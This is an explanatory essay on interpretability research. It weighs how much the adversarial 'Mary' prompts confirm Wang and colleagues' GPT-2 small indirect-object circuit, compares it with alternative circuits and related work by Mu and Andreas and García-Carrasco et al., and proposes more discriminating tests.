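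Both the adversarial failures and many of the ordinary errors therefore pass through heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, using inputs that their ablated circuit leaves out. The verbal account predicts harm from a second "Mary", but it doesn't explain why, in the ordinary errors, "Sara" should be harder to predict as the recipient of a bone than of a snack, or why some recipients' names should be harder to retrieve than others. The extended circuit also misses 56 of the 225 errors, and their causes remain unknown.

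## Judging how much the successful prediction proves

Wang and colleagues offer the adversarial prompts as a way to evaluate what they learned from the circuit, an idea they take from *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research. In it, Räuker, Ho and colleagues complain that researchers often treat a plausible explanation of a network as a finding when it is still a hypothesis. The weakest check, in their view, is to look at a component and give it a label that seems to fit. It is somewhat better to derive a simple prediction from the label and confirm it. They prefer to judge an explanation by whether it helps people do something useful with the network, such as editing it predictably or finding inputs on which it fails.

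Finding adversarial prompts is a good candidate for this kind of test because researchers must predict how the model will handle text it has not yet processed, and the result is easy to score. It is also useful to engineers, who need to know which inputs make a system fail.

### The case for the result

None of the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to map the circuit mentions the indirect object twice, so the adversarial prompts lay outside that data. Räuker and colleagues warn that an interpretation is only known to hold on the kind of data it has been tested on. In this case, Wang and colleagues extrapolated and correctly predicted the direction of the effect.

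The prediction could easily have failed, since a second "Mary" might have helped the model. Instead, the error rate rose to 23.4%, and the control prompts caused no such rise. One author found the prompts after about an hour of thought.

A researcher who had helped the team answer its peer reviewers later praised this use of the circuit, but thought the circuit was probably incomplete and overfit to its metric. By overfit, the researcher meant that the circuit matches the model's average logit difference better than it matches the model's results on individual prompts, which Miller and colleagues also found.

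Wang and colleagues had themselves found evidence that the circuit was incomplete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two logit differences. The two stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they chose heads one at a time to widen the gap, they found sets that left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the normal logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something substantial, yet the prediction drawn from it came true, so a prediction of this kind evidently doesn't require a very accurate description of the model.

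### Whether anyone needed the circuit

Wang and colleagues concede that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. In every ordinary IOI prompt, the wrong name occurs twice and the right name once. Anyone who noticed this might suspect that the model relies on it and test it with a sentence in which both names occur twice.

Checking the suspicion would take minutes. At an error rate of 23.4%, 20 adversarial prompts should produce four or five errors, while 20 ordinary prompts have a 13% chance of producing any. Thinking of the right change to make is harder. A person who sees only the model's outputs could vary the object, the place, the verb, the order of the names or the length of the sentence. The circuit is a reason to try repetition first.

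We don't know how much effort that saves, because nobody timed a person working without the circuit. The hour also excludes the work of finding the circuit. That work would matter less if the same circuit led to many successful predictions, but Wang and colleagues report only this one family of prompts. They also don't say whether they tried other ideas that failed. A single success is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it came from, and Räuker and colleagues describe presenting only a method's best cases as pervasive in the field.

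People who look only at outputs also find failures that the three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, found GPT-2 small's weakness on "the keys" by sorting its mistakes by object.

### What the failures confirm about the heads

A result supports one hypothesis over another only if the two make different predictions. A much simpler hypothesis than the circuit is that GPT-2 small tends to avoid names that have occurred more than once. This hypothesis involves no heads, but it also implies that a second "Mary" will hurt performance and that a third "John" will not. The adversarial prompts therefore support it at least as well as they support the 26 heads. The evidence for the heads comes from elsewhere, mainly from experiments in which researchers replaced the heads' outputs and watched the answer change.

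Recent work on alternative circuits gives evidence for this possibility. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that a language model has a single mechanism for each ability. They treat GPT-2 small as a network of roughly 32,500 connections and train a search procedure to pick a small subset that can do the IOI task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeat the search with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier solution.

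Two of the resulting circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each ranks the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. Only 11 connections appear in all 20 circuits found this way, which have an average accuracy of 99.6%.

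They also found a circuit with three connections that is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to.

The wiring suggests that such a small circuit could work by effectively counting names. Nothing reaches the queries or keys of head 10.7, so it has no basis for favouring any position and should attend to all of them about equally. Each mention of a name then lowers that name's score a little. John is mentioned twice and Mary once, so Mary ends up with the higher score.

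If this reading is right, the three-connection circuit would also be prone to error on the adversarial prompts, because each name occurs twice. It would still favour Mary on the control prompts, where John occurs three times. Wang and colleagues drew the same predictions from their algorithm, but this circuit contains no S-Inhibition Heads or Name Movers.

A good objection to treating such circuits as rivals is that the intact model may not use the same connections that can do the task in isolation. In the full model, head 10.7 attends mostly to Mary, which works against the right answer. It helps in the three-connection circuit only because the search has cut off the inputs that normally direct its attention.

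How much the circuits differ also depends on the criterion used to find them. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the circuits only had to pick the right name. The figure rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Chen and colleagues think the stricter criterion keeps connections that have little to do with the task, which makes the circuits look more stable than they are. But a circuit meant to explain the model should arguably match more than its choice between two names, and on that view much of the variety comes from a lenient criterion.

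Either way, circuits that agree on ordinary prompts may disagree on new ones. Running all 20 on the adversarial prompts would show which of them fail where the model fails. The prompts would be much better evidence than they are now if only some of the circuits did, but useless for choosing between them if all did.

The "Mary Park" prompts separate some of these accounts. A circuit that counts names would count the "Mary" in a place name as another mention, which implies a substantial drop, as does the simple claim about repeated names. The actual drop was small. This is evidence against both as descriptions of the intact model, and it fits an account in which the S-Inhibition Heads must first pick up the repeat. However, nobody published that account of the place names before seeing the result.

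### Other failing inputs found with the help of internals

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) similarly used explanations to construct inputs that a model gets wrong. They studied an image classifier that names the type of scene in a photograph. For each of 512 neurons in a late layer, they searched for the logical formula that best described when it was active. One neuron responded to water or rivers that were not blue, and it contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the classifier switched to "grotto". A different neuron, which contributed to the label "clean room", also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the classifier label it "clean room".

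Mu and Andreas did the same with a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" and pushed the model toward labeling the pair a contradiction. When the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, the model correctly labeled "The ladies are cooking" as following from it. They then changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor rules out, and the model labeled the pair a contradiction.

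These examples raise the same doubt about what a success confirms. The change to the water also fooled several other classifiers, which have different neurons. Mu and Andreas reasonably take this as a sign of bias in the shared training data. The igloo example did not transfer in this way, so it is better evidence about the particular network. Mu and Andreas contrast their approach with black-box search, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, but they give no measured comparison. Their hand-made examples show that an explanation can help someone find a failure, but not how often it does or whether search would have been slower.

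In their 2024 paper *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo worked in the opposite order. They had GPT-2 small supply the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", where the answer is O. They first identified three important heads, 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10, but did not use them to predict which acronyms would fail. They found the failures with an automatic search, which used the model's gradients (how a small change to the input would affect the output) to replace the third word until the model made a mistake.

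The search produced 1,000 failing acronyms, and those whose last letter should have been A or S were heavily over-represented. García-Carrasco and colleagues then measured how much each head contributed to the errors. Head 10.10, which Wang and colleagues list as a Backup Name Mover, contributed the most and tended to push the model toward predicting Q.

Here, search found the fault first, and the circuit then helped to locate it in the model, which is useful but is not prediction. García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that their search scales better than trying words at random, but they did not compare it with a search that sees only outputs. Their method suggests a comparison for the IOI prompts, which is to let a gradient search write the filler sentence and see whether it produces "Mary had a good day" or something that lowers the model's performance more.

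### A test that would discriminate better

A prediction of size, written down before anyone runs the prompts, would test the heads much more severely than a prediction of direction. The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their swapping experiments could supply one. It gives a logit difference of 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 when both the position signal and the token signal point to John, and −3.30 when both point to Mary. Suppose that on an adversarial prompt a share α of the S-Inhibition Heads' signal concerns Mary and the rest concerns John. If the two parts simply add up, then

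logit difference ≈ 3.30 (1 − 2α)

The second "Mary" does no harm if α is zero. If α is one half, the signals cancel, as the three-step algorithm implies. The measured value of 1.23 corresponds to an α of about 0.31.

A researcher could estimate α from the heads' attention to the second "Mary" and the second "John", and record the logit difference it implies before looking at the model's answers. The estimate could be far off, because attention only roughly indicates how much information a head passes on and the heads are not equally important. But a close match across several kinds of filler would be hard to explain without the S-Inhibition Heads, since no number follows from the simpler claim that the model avoids repeated names.

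Whether the circuit helps people find failures is a separate matter, and settling it requires a comparison group. Researchers could assign people at random to one of three conditions, with the same time and the same number of trial prompts:

- One group sees only the model's outputs.
- Another also gets a one-sentence rule, such as "the model avoids repeated names".
- The last group gets the full circuit, with its heads and their connections.

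Each group would submit new kinds of prompts with a predicted error rate for each, and the researchers would score them on names and objects that nobody had used during the trial. Failed submissions would also count. An automatic search with the same number of trial prompts would show whether people add anything. Comparing the last two groups would show whether knowing the circuit in detail helps more than reading a one-sentence summary of it.

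The IOI task is no longer suitable because too many potential participants know the answer. A new task would be better, and Räuker and colleagues recommend choosing tasks at random, or even choosing hard ones, so that methods aren't judged only on behaviour that is easy to explain. They also favour planting a known flaw in a model and asking people to find it. The experimenters then know what there is to find and can count what each group missed, which they can't do with GPT-2 small's natural failures. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, so a good result would still need checking on an unaltered model.
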